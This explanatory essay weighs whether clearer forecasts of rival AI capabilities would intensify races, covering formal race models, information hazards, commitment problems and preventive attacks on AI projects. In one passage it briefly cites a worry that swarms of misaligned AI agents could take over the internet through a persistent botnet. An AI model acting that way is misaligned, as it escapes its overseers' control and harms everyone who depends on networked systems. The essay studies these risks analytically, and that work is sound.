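# Whether clearer forecasts of rivals' AI capabilities would intensify races

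## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

An AI race is a competition between rival teams, whether companies or governments, to be the first to develop advanced artificial intelligence. Such races matter mainly for their effect on safety. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *AI race* explains that a team can plausibly improve its chances of winning by relaxing its precautions, and that the prize is large enough to tempt it to do so. Many people who worry about this also want better forecasts of AI progress and better intelligence about who is building what. These goals may conflict, because a government or company that knows its rivals' capabilities might race harder than one that can only guess.

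Suppose a government has long believed that its nearest rival's AI is eighteen months behind its own, and a new assessment puts the gap at three months. The government might speed up. A six-week safety test uses up a twelfth of an eighteen-month lead but half of a three-month one, so officials who used to accept the test may now want to skip it. The government might instead relax. If the rival stays close by copying whatever the leader releases, going faster only speeds up the rival too, and the government may decide that the lead was never worth the effort of keeping it. Negotiation also becomes more attractive, because a rival three months behind has something to give up in a deal, while one eighteen months behind had very little. Some officials will argue for sabotage, perhaps a cyberattack on the rival's data centres, while their own side is still ahead.

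All four guesses are reasonable, and the number alone is not enough to tell which is right. Much depends on what else the assessment contains, who has read it and whether they believe it.

### What a forecast can reveal, and to whom

A forecast about a rival can reveal its position (how capable it is now), timing (when it will reach a given capability), or the stakes (what reaching that capability would be worth or would risk).

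Most published comparisons estimate where rivals stand now. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. That figure doesn't show whether the gap is closing or widening, or whether it depends on what the leader does next. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Joachim Schaeffer (2026) argue that an American government considering a slowdown needs to know what the gap would become if it slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The larger the derived part, the more an American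 slowdown would slow China as well.

Forecasts of the stakes can encourage either caution or haste. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A government that believes this has a reason to slow down, however advanced its rival's AI is. But the same government would have a reason to hurry if it believed a forecast that the first country to build AI this capable will dominate all the others.

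Who learns the forecast also matters. Formal models of races usually compare private information, where each side knows only its own capability, with public information, where each side also knows its rival's. Real intelligence often falls between the two. If the government in the example learned of the three-month gap from a spy, it could speed up quietly, and the rival would have nothing to react to until the results appeared. If both governments read the figure in a published benchmark, each would also know that the other had read it. That would make it hard to bluff about their positions, which may help a negotiation, but each side would also have to consider how the other would respond to the news.

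Estimates of a rival's capabilities can also be inaccurate. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, informed observers disagreed about how far behind the frontier it was. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, said at least four months, with a median guess of six. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce summarised it under a headline that put the gap at a "couple of weeks". According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that open models in general were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. A government could justify very different policies depending on which estimate it chose.

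Rivals' AI capabilities are hard to estimate partly because outsiders mostly see released models, while companies keep stronger ones in-house. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this formally by assuming that a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a deployment lag. If rivals are three months apart, a lag of similar length would make an estimate of that gap nearly useless.

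Trust is separate from accuracy because policymakers can ignore an accurate forecast and base a year of policy on a mistaken one from a source they respect. The source can also have an interest in the answer, as OpenAI did in a case reported by The Washington Times (2025). Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, its staff told senior US officials that the company believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek's model then stunned government and industry, according to Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials.

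### Three meanings of "intensify"

People who say that information would intensify a race may mean that rivals would put in more effort, in the form of money, chips and researchers. In military technology, for example, armed forces elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems and counter-drone defences as drones proved decisive in Ukraine. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes this pattern as a demand signal for rivals.

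They may instead mean less safety, as when a developer shortens its testing, releases a model its own staff distrust, or moves researchers from safety work to capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that otherwise responsible actors could cut corners because they fear that the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. It also says that racing is likely to promote secrecy. If so, a race intensified by information may later leave everyone with less information.

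They may also mean a greater risk of attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that if governments come to think AI favours the attacker, each will fear that waiting gives its rival the advantage, and so will have an incentive to strike first.

These outcomes can occur separately. A company that doubles both its budget and its safety team has raised its effort without becoming more careless. A government may sabotage a rival's data centre to avoid having to speed up its own AI development. An experiment showing that people work harder when they can see a competitor is therefore evidence about effort, but only weak evidence about safety or war.

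### Races, stockpiles and reasons to strike

From here on, "race" means a competition to be first to a technology, in which each side can gain speed by spending less on safety. A contest to stockpile existing weapons, by contrast, has no finishing line. Two states that both know how to build missiles can keep adding to their arsenals, and if one falls behind, it can build more next year. It can estimate how many it needs from a reliable count of the other's missiles, and rough equality may satisfy both.

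A technology race has something closer to a finishing line, though nobody knows exactly where it is. The EA Forum entry describes a winner-take-all structure, in which the first team to develop the technology gets all or most of the benefits because of feedback loops that magnify them. AI that speeds up AI research would be one such loop. Matching the winner a year later might then be worth little. The danger is different as well. A missile threatens the country it is aimed at, but an AI system that its developer cannot control threatens the developer too. The history of nuclear stockpiles is for these reasons a poorer guide to AI than the history of the attempts to build the first bomb, though the phrase "AI arms race" blurs the two. (Strictly, it refers to competition for military superiority through AI.)

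Some writers doubt that governments are in a race at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an essay on artificial general intelligence, pointed in mid-2025 to governments' relatively small investments in cutting-edge systems, the continuing movement of talent between countries, and the number of leading models whose weights anyone could download. It judged that all of this would be quite unlikely in a real race. The observation is more than a year old, but it suggests that a forecast might start a race as well as speed one up.

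Two quantities describe how fierce a race is. Enmity is how much a side loses if its rival wins instead, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as much as in an AI disaster). If a side's own victory is worth 1 and an AI disaster is worth 0, then a rival's victory is worth 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 0.2, a rival's victory is still worth 0.8, so risking disaster to prevent it makes little sense, whereas at 0.9 it is worth only 0.1. Decisiveness is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When it is low, luck matters more and a three-month lead is less of an advantage.

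The remaining terms come from the study of war. A security dilemma arises when what one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe. Suppose the government in the example builds a large computing centre to defend its networks. The rival cannot tell what the chips will be used for, so it assumes the centre is preparation for an attack and builds its own. Better information could help if it showed the rival that the centre was defensive.

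Clearer forecasts would help less with a commitment problem. A state about to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its later strength, so a deal can fail even when both sides know all the facts. For example, the leader might offer to share the benefits of its AI if the laggard stops competing. Once the laggard has stopped, nothing forces the leader to keep its promise, and a precise forecast of the leader's future strength makes that risk more obvious. Verification, which means checking that parties are keeping an agreement, can catch cheating while the agreement lasts, but it cannot by itself make a much stronger party continue to honour the terms.

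A laggard may consider a preventive attack, which is force or sabotage used now because the laggard expects its rival to be stronger later. A pre-emptive attack is force used because a state believes its rival is about to strike. Forecasts of timing mostly affect decisions about preventive attacks, since they concern strength months or years ahead, while pre-emption depends on warnings of what the rival will do in the next hours or days.

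These terms only partly apply to companies. Companies can cut safety work and steal from each other, but they do not use military force against each other, and courts can enforce contracts between them, which eases the commitment problem. Unlike states, though, they may be legally forbidden to agree on how fast to develop AI. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are legally challenging and will need government support.

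### Why the question is live

AI itself may soon make such forecasts easy to produce. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published several proposals for this. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2025) suggested that AI forecasting systems with strong track records could "align expectations between parties", and that automated negotiation could help companies and nations find alternatives to racing. Forethought's *Design sketches: tools for strategic awareness* (February 2026) described three tools in more detail.

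"Ambient superforecasting" would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine answers questions about the present. A superforecaster is a person with an unusually good record of prediction. The system would turn a vague question into several precise ones that events can settle, look up how often similar things have happened, search for other evidence, and return probabilities with an explanation. A mock-up of the system shows a user asking how good British AI will be in two years, which is the kind of question a rival would ask.

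"Scenario planning on tap" would take a description of a situation and a proposed action, identify the main actors, and simulate their decisions hundreds of times, with a "game-master" system judging the consequences of each move. A government could use it to explore what a rival might do if the government slowed down. "Automated OSINT" would help readers interpret current events through open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of publicly available material. The tool would check a news story against a database of organisations and people, then report the likely incentives behind it and what a reader could infer about things not yet public.

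Forethought expects such tools to help individuals make better decisions. It also expects a collective benefit, because manipulating narratives or exploiting an information advantage becomes much harder when many people have similar analyses. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), the series that contains these sketches, also includes proposals for confidential monitoring and verification, which would let parties make deals that depend on sensitive facts without disclosing those facts directly.

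The sketches list several drawbacks. Schemers could use the tools to plan ways to benefit themselves at the world's expense. If the quality of the answers keeps rising with the computing power used, the richest actors could use their superior foresight to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Actors with private information would keep a large advantage, and automated OSINT would give organisations new reasons to reveal facts selectively. Users might also trust the outputs too much, and past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions. Forethought's best guess is that the overall effect would be positive, especially if access is broad, but it calls this a judgement worth revisiting. Forethought's later article *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds to the concern about access by arguing that, as research becomes automated, anyone willing to devote enough computing power will be able to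 build strong versions of the tools quickly. A government or a leading AI company could well have them before the public does.

Accurate forecasts could intensify a race even between two well-meaning governments with equal access to them, because both might respond to the same forecast by speeding up AI development.

Safety-minded proposals for ordinary espionage raise the same issue. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations for managing the risks of automated AI research. It wants US intelligence agencies to collect more on Chinese AI executives, researchers, regulators and computer systems, and to develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's consent. It also wants a longer American lead, to allow more time for safety work, and better verification technology, so the two countries can agree on limits. Amodei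 likewise wants to slow the growth of capabilities without giving up the American lead, and to seek global coordination while recognizing that compliance is hard to check. Both plans need good information about China and rest on the assumption that it will do more to support restraint than to undermine it.

There are four competing views on whether that assumption is sound. The most pessimistic view of the effect on developers is that a team that sees a close rival cuts back on safety to stay ahead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman supplied a formal model of this effect. People more concerned with war expect forecasts that a rival will soon pull ahead to encourage sabotage or attack while there is still time. A third view is that uncertainty is the greater danger, because a government that cannot see its rival's progress may assume the worst and race to close a lead that does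 not exist. The fourth is that governments' understanding of the stakes matters more than their knowledge of who is ahead. *Against racing to AGI* lends support to this view by arguing that racing is worthwhile only if one's opponent also races.

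## The view that seeing a close rival leads developers to cut safety

A developer that sees a rival close behind may conclude that taking a large risk with safety is its best option, even if it has an accurate estimate of the rival's progress and knows that a disaster would ruin it along with everyone else. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave this argument its standard mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. They conclude in the abstract that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and about their own, but their equations support the claim about other teams' capabilities only under some conditions.

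### The rules of the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. As before, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity.

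The maximum µ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so the weakest possible team can catch the strongest by giving up safety altogether if µ is 1, but can close only a quarter of the gap if µ is 4. If full precautions would slow any team by six months, for example, a capability difference of 1 represents a six-month lead, and a µ of 4 means that rivals could be up to two years apart.

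Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. Teams could reach it without calculating it. Each might cut safety a little in response to the others, and keep cutting until no team wanted to go further.

### Three states of knowledge

When capabilities are unknown, a team does not know even its own, so all teams choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 4, a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by 0.01 divided by 4, or a quarter of a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster, which adds half a percentage point to its chance of causing one. The added risk outweighs the gain, so both teams stay fully safe and the risk of disaster is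 0. In general, the equilibrium safety level is µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, with a ceiling of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the real situation in 2013 was close to one in which teams do not know their own capability, because AI researchers knew what resources and knowledge they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it.

Under private information, where each team knows only its own capability, less capable teams take fewer precautions. For two teams, the equilibrium safety level is the team's capability divided by 1 plus the enmity, again with a ceiling of 1. At an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and any team with a capability of 2 or more takes full precautions. The more capable team always wins, so a disaster can happen only when both teams' capabilities are below 2. If µ is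 4, that happens a quarter of the time, and the winner's risk in those cases averages one third, so the overall risk of disaster is one twelfth, or about 8%.

Under public information, and for a given level of enmity, the leader's safety depends only on the size of its lead. The leader would like to take full precautions, but it must not give the runner-up a reason to overtake. Let Δ be the lead, e the enmity and s the leader's safety level. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s × (1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI succeeds multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, and overtaking is worth more if s is any higher, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

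At an enmity of 1, the leader can spend as much time on safety as the length of its lead. The government in the earlier example believed it was eighteen months ahead, so it had more than enough time for six months of full precautions. If it learned that its lead was really three months, it would cut its safety level to 0.5 and accept an even chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, a three-month lead would still be enough for full precautions, because the rival would have less to gain by overtaking.

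With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 4, the risk of disaster under public information averages about 23%, nearly three times the risk under private information. Much of the increase comes from races between two strong teams. If their capabilities are 3.5 and 3.4 and each team knows only its own, both take full precautions. If each also knows the other's capability, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

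### When public information is safer

The ranking of private and public information can reverse. For two teams, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | Capabilities unknown | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

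In the last row, a team would need a capability of 1.5 to take full precautions under private information, and no team can exceed 1. Every team therefore skips some precautions, even one that is far ahead without knowing it. Suppose the capabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of one third, which means a 67% risk of disaster. If it could see its lead of 0.4, it would raise its safety level to 0.8 and the risk would fall to 20%.

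Public information still makes a close race more dangerous, even with the same enmity and µ. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, seeing the rival doubles the leader's risk from 40% to 80%. The formulas imply that information raises the risk whenever the lead is less than a third of the leader's capability. This is true of a third of the possible races, but the fall in risk in the other two thirds outweighs the rise. The model therefore gives more support to the claim that discovering a close rival is dangerous than to the claim that better information is dangerous in general. Someone deciding whether to fund a forecast doesn't yet know whether it will reveal a close race.

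At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer on average than private information when µ, the importance of capability, is below about 1.67. At an enmity of 1, it is never safer. The relative disadvantage of public information also grows with µ. With two teams and a high µ, doubling µ cuts the risk to a quarter under private information but only roughly halves it under public information. This is because a disaster under private information requires both teams to be weak, which quickly becomes rare as µ rises, while under public information the teams only need to be close in capability.

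Adding rivals makes public information even more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 12% to about 27%, because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. Under private information, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak enough to cut safety.

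AI companies in 2026 test their own models extensively but know less about the models their competitors keep in-house, so their situation resembles the private case. A forecast of rivals' positions would move them towards the public case, which may raise or lower the risk. The zero in the "unknown" column is not an argument against such a forecast, because companies already know about their own capabilities. It may be an argument against some forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. A company can know exactly how its model performs without knowing how much work remains before it has transformative AI, and a reliable forecast of that would remove some of the ignorance that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind. In their model, reducing that ignorance always increases the danger. But the model leaves out the possibility that a company would become more careful if it learned that dangerous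 AI was close.

### Information hazards

Armstrong and colleagues describe their result as a special case of an information hazard. The term comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, so an estimate of Chinese progress that frightened Washington into racing would be an information hazard only if it were accurate.

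Some of his examples involve one party learning something that helps it against another, such as a burglar who finds out when a house will be empty. In the race model, all the teams can be worse off when they all learn the same true facts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper on having AI firms promise to share extraordinary profits, uses the model to calculate what a firm can expect before it knows its place in the race. For two teams with an enmity of 1, each team's expected payoff is half the chance that the race ends safely. If µ is 4, the payoff is 0.50 when capabilities are unknown, 0.46 under private information and 0.39 under public information. Both teams would therefore prefer in advance to keep capabilities secret. Once capabilities were public, neither team could gain by ignoring the information.

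Bostrom's category of commitment hazards helps to explain why. These are cases in which learning something makes it harder to commit credibly to a course of action. His example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer swerve at the last moment, which may convince the other driver to give way. Similarly, a runner-up in a technology race that cannot see the leader cannot work out how much safety it would have to give up to get in front.

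Bostrom catalogued possible harms from information without estimating how common they were or weighing them against its benefits, so calling a forecast an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it. A disclosure may also be both hazardous and beneficial, as *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders could start patching, but competitors also learned that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws.

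In Ding's model, a laboratory with verifiable evidence of a danger decides whether to publish a warning, and a rival then decides whether to bring forward its next research effort. The rival benefits from speeding up only if the laboratory is likely enough to have made an advance worth pursuing. Suppose the rival's threshold is 50%, and 60% of the laboratories with such evidence have made an advance. If all of them published, the rival would speed up after every warning. But the advanced laboratories have the most to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often, which makes a warning weaker evidence of an advance. Unless the reward for reporting is large, the rival's estimate after a warning is exactly 50% in equilibrium, and it speeds up after some warnings and not others.

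Warnings can still reduce the risk of an accident. If a laboratory's only reward for publishing a warning is that an accident becomes less likely, it will publish only when the benefit of the patches outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Outside rewards, such as a government subsidy for reporting, weaken that guarantee because a laboratory may then gain from publishing a warning that raises the overall risk.

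Ding also cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is evidence that rivals redirect effort when they hear of progress, but it does not show that OpenAI cut any safety work to do so. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) bear more directly on how competitors treat safety.

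### The jump between winning and losing

In the 2013 model, the developer with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Under public information, a runner-up that is just barely behind can therefore turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a tiny amount of safety. A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, compares this to a cliff. A player at the bottom will always accept slightly more risk to get to the top, because the gain is large and the added risk can be as small as the player likes.

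The post replaces the cliff with a slope, on which extra spending on capabilities gradually raises the chance of winning. A developer then gains by moving resources from safety to capabilities only if

On this view, a developer has reason to cut safety when the relative fall in the chance that its AI is safe, divided by the relative rise in its chance of winning, is less than its relative loss if the rival wins.

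When both sides are equally safe, the term on the right is the enmity. Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance of building a safe AI, and the enmity is 0.5. If one of them shortens its testing, its chance of safety falls from 80% to 76%. It gains only if this raises its chance of winning to about 56% or more. A close rival may still tempt it to do so, but the temptation now depends on how much speed it gains from shorter testing. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later studied how different levels of information affect races with uncertain winners, discussed under decisiveness below.

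A reader replying to the post used the same point to explain why information looked so harmful in the 2013 model. If the danger comes from the cliff, anything that blurs the cliff makes the race safer, including ignorance of a rival's capability. The reader argued that the cliff mostly doesn't exist in reality, because nobody can be sure who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. More information about rivals would then probably do no harm at the margin.

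The first of those reasons is stronger. No developer knows exactly how much progress will be enough to win, so a small visible lead cannot guarantee victory. The second reason does not hold in a winner-take-all race, though even there uncertainty about who will win would weaken the incentive to cut safety.

Another reader thought most of the pressure to cut safety came from the money and power that slightly better AI brings at every stage, and from a company's need to show something profitable to pay for a large research team. If so, hiding rivals' progress would do little to remove the temptation to skimp on safety.

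The post's formula also suggests that a rival's carelessness can matter as much as its speed. In an example that a commenter corrected, a developer that doesn't mind who wins faces a rival that is less safe and more likely to finish first. The developer can spend less on safety, which raises its chance of winning towards one half but lowers its safety towards the rival's level. This is worthwhile if its chance of winning starts below a quarter. A forecast that a careless rival is far ahead could therefore lead even a well-meaning developer to cut safety in the hope of beating it.

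### Enmity and disagreement about risk

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams share the same level of enmity, and note that a refined model could vary it. Their derivation shows that the runner-up's enmity would matter most under public information. The runner-up's temptation to overtake limits how safe the leader can be, and that temptation depends on how much the runner-up minds losing. A leader with no ill will towards anyone would still have to cut safety if its nearest rival dreaded its success. Enmity may also differ between kinds of race. Executives at one AI company might expect to live comfortably if a competitor built safe AI first, while a government might expect a foreign rival's victory to end its independence.

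The model also assumes that everyone agrees on how much danger a given cut in safety adds. In the 2013 equilibrium, the runner-up holds back because it knows that overtaking would probably end in disaster. If it believed that its AI would be safe without precautions, it would try to overtake no matter how much safety it had to give up, and the leader could not prevent this by cutting its own safety to Δ/e. A forecast that changed the runner-up's view of the danger might then improve safety more than one that changed its estimate of the gap.

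A rival's strength may raise or lower the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though the technology has a negative expected value for them. News that a rival has bought more chips would be good evidence that it will move faster, but poor evidence by itself that it will be less safe.

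### Time to respond and room to bargain

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so no team can slow down, see whether its rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh make this criticism in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and offer a model in which firms can respond to each other. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Beyond a certain point, each firm would rather stop, provided the other stops too.

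If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news can also backfire, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. If the firms only moderately trust each other to act rationally, a modest improvement in transparency can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, while a larger improvement restores it.

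*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a related result for firms that can slow down and speed up at will. If two firms have settled on a safe pace of half their top speed, and each can hide its internal models for six months, a firm that secretly returned to top speed would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival found out. At intermediate levels of disaster risk, mutual restraint lasts only if firms can discover such a change soon enough. When the risk is low, they race no matter how quickly they can see each other's progress.

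In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams see how capable a rival is, while in the two later models, firms see whether a rival is slowing down. A one-off report that a competitor is three months behind gives only information about capability. It could therefore create the pressure that the 2013 model describes and do little to help the two sides restrain each other. Continuous monitoring would also show whether the competitor is slowing down.

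The teams also cannot negotiate. For the two teams with capabilities of 3.5 and 3.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader's expected payoff under public information is 0.1 and the runner-up's is 0. If they tossed a coin and let the winner proceed alone with full precautions, each could expect 0.5. Both would gain, and with public information they would know it. But they would face a commitment problem, because the loser of the toss would have a strong incentive to start racing again.

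Armstrong and colleagues recognise that agreements could move teams away from a dangerous equilibrium. They also suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects to reduce enmity or the number of competitors. They recommend encouraging teams to share more information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. A footnote adds that such secrecy can interfere with trust and make agreements harder to reach. Yet rivals with high enmity, whom they would advise to keep secrets, are often the ones that most need an agreement.

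## The view that forecasts of a rival's lead invite sabotage or attack

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams can respond to a strong rival only by taking more risks with their own AI. A government that expects to fall behind could also use force to slow its rival down. Theorists of war explained the logic of such attacks well before anyone applied it to AI.

### How a foreseen shift in power can cause war

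Fighting destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should always be some division that rational leaders on both sides would prefer to a war. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why states might fail to agree on one. Sometimes they have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. But states that agree about the facts can also go to war because of a commitment problem.

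Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year, such as trade and influence in a region, and each gets 50. One expects its rival to make a military breakthrough next year, which would cut its own share to 10. If it fought now, it would have an even chance of winning everything, but the war would permanently destroy a fifth of the value. Fighting is therefore worth 40 a year on average, or 400 over ten years. Waiting is worth at most 190 over the same period, even if the rival hands over the entire 100 in the first year.

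The rival would also like to avoid this war, which is worth only 40 a year to each side. Both would be better off if it gave the other state 45 a year forever and kept 55. But after its breakthrough, the rival could cut that 45 to 10, and the other state could do nothing about it. Both governments know this, so the other state can't rely on the offer. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the rival ever to attack.

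Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how the decision depends on the cost of war. In his model, if both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state is sure to attack when

f × (1 − d) > d

where f is the fall in its chance of winning a war and d is the share of the value that a war would destroy. If its chance of winning is about to fall from 50% to 10%, f is 0.4, and attacking pays if war would destroy less than about 29% of the value. Powell assumes that the declining state makes the offers and so keeps whatever the two sides save by avoiding war. With a fifth of the value at risk, it could expect 28 a year after the breakthrough instead of 10. A state that expected only 10, whatever a war might cost, would eventually gain by fighting unless the war destroyed more than 80% of the value.

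The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the same 40-point fall took twenty years, the state would lose only two points a year, and its rival could compensate it along the way. The state would then have a reason to attack only if war would destroy less than about 2% of the value. A forecast that AI will transform military power within a year is therefore more dangerous than a forecast of the same change over two decades.

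War between nuclear powers would probably destroy far more than 29% of what they were fighting over, so the argument applies more readily to sabotage. Suppose a cyberattack by the declining state had an even chance of delaying the breakthrough by a year. Each year of delay lets the state keep 50 instead of 10, so the attempt is worth 20, and it makes sense if the state expects to lose less than that from retaliation. A forecast with a precise date would help it choose when to strike, because the rival could repair the damage in time if the attack came several years early, and an attack a month late would be wasted.

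Fearon also points out that a rising state may have an incentive to give away some of the sources of its new strength, because this can remove the other side's reason to attack. In an AI race, the leader might give its rival access to its models or computing power. That would work better than a promise to share the benefits later, if the leader could not revoke the access.

### Evidence from weapons programmes

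The simplest versions of these models treat a shift in power as something that happens to states, like unequal economic growth. But developing new weapons is usually a choice, and the threat of attack may deter it. *Known Unknowns*, by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), models a state that decides whether to arm while a rival watches for signs of it. If the rival can see the decision perfectly and would attack in response, the state doesn't arm and there is no war.

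If a state can arm without its rival noticing, it may be tempted to try, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone. Some of those attacks will hit states that were not arming, and Debs and Monteiro used the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as their example. They also found that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit such states.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe studied nuclear programmes whose progress a rival can observe only imperfectly. They found that a programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence alone. This makes sense because a programme ten years from success may fail without interference, so a worried rival can wait, but waiting is much riskier if the programme seems a year from success.

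Better intelligence could prevent an attack by showing that a feared nuclear programme does not exist, or trigger one by showing that a known programme is nearly finished. AI is closer to the second case. It is already well known that American and Chinese companies are trying to build more powerful systems, so a forecast mostly adds information about how long they will take. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an AI programme lacks the obvious point of completion that a bomb programme has.

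### The fear of being struck first

A forecast might also make the stronger side want to attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. His example was a householder with a gun who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Similarly, a government that reads a forecast of its own breakthrough may realise that its rival has read it too, and may attack the forces the rival would use to stop it.

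Theorists disagree about whether such fears can cause a war by themselves. According to Fearon, Powell argued in 1989 that this dynamic does not exist between rational adversaries. Fearon thinks two states should usually be able to avoid war by talking if neither wants to attack unless the other does.

A large advantage from striking first is harder to overcome through negotiation. Suppose a state would win 60% of the time if it attacked first and 40% of the time if its rival did. In Fearon's model, no peaceful division is then stable unless the two sides' combined costs of war are at least 20% of what is at stake. Even so, Fearon expects first-strike advantages mainly to make other disputes harder to settle. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they did not conclude that this made war unavoidable.

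### Who might attack an AI project

Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the theory of preventive attack to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). An attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves, or the people who build and fund them. It could use missiles, cyberattacks, covert sabotage, assassination or threats. Mueller notes that states have used or considered nearly all of these methods against nuclear programmes or other weapons.

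The most obvious attacker is a state that expects to lose the race, but Mueller adds that a state that had already won might attack to preserve its advantage. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but think a war to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more likely than a war to prevent one. One possible reason is that AGI would make an attack easier for the state that had it, while a laggard would have to take on a stronger opponent. If so, a report that the laggard is catching up may be more dangerous than a report that the leader is pulling away.

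Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed the variables in their framework in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025). The risk of a preventive attack depends on the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Forecasts of AI progress affect the shift that leaders expect, while a list of the rival's most important data centres would affect whether an attack could work. Intelligence agencies may collect both, but a government could publish a forecast without helping anyone choose targets.

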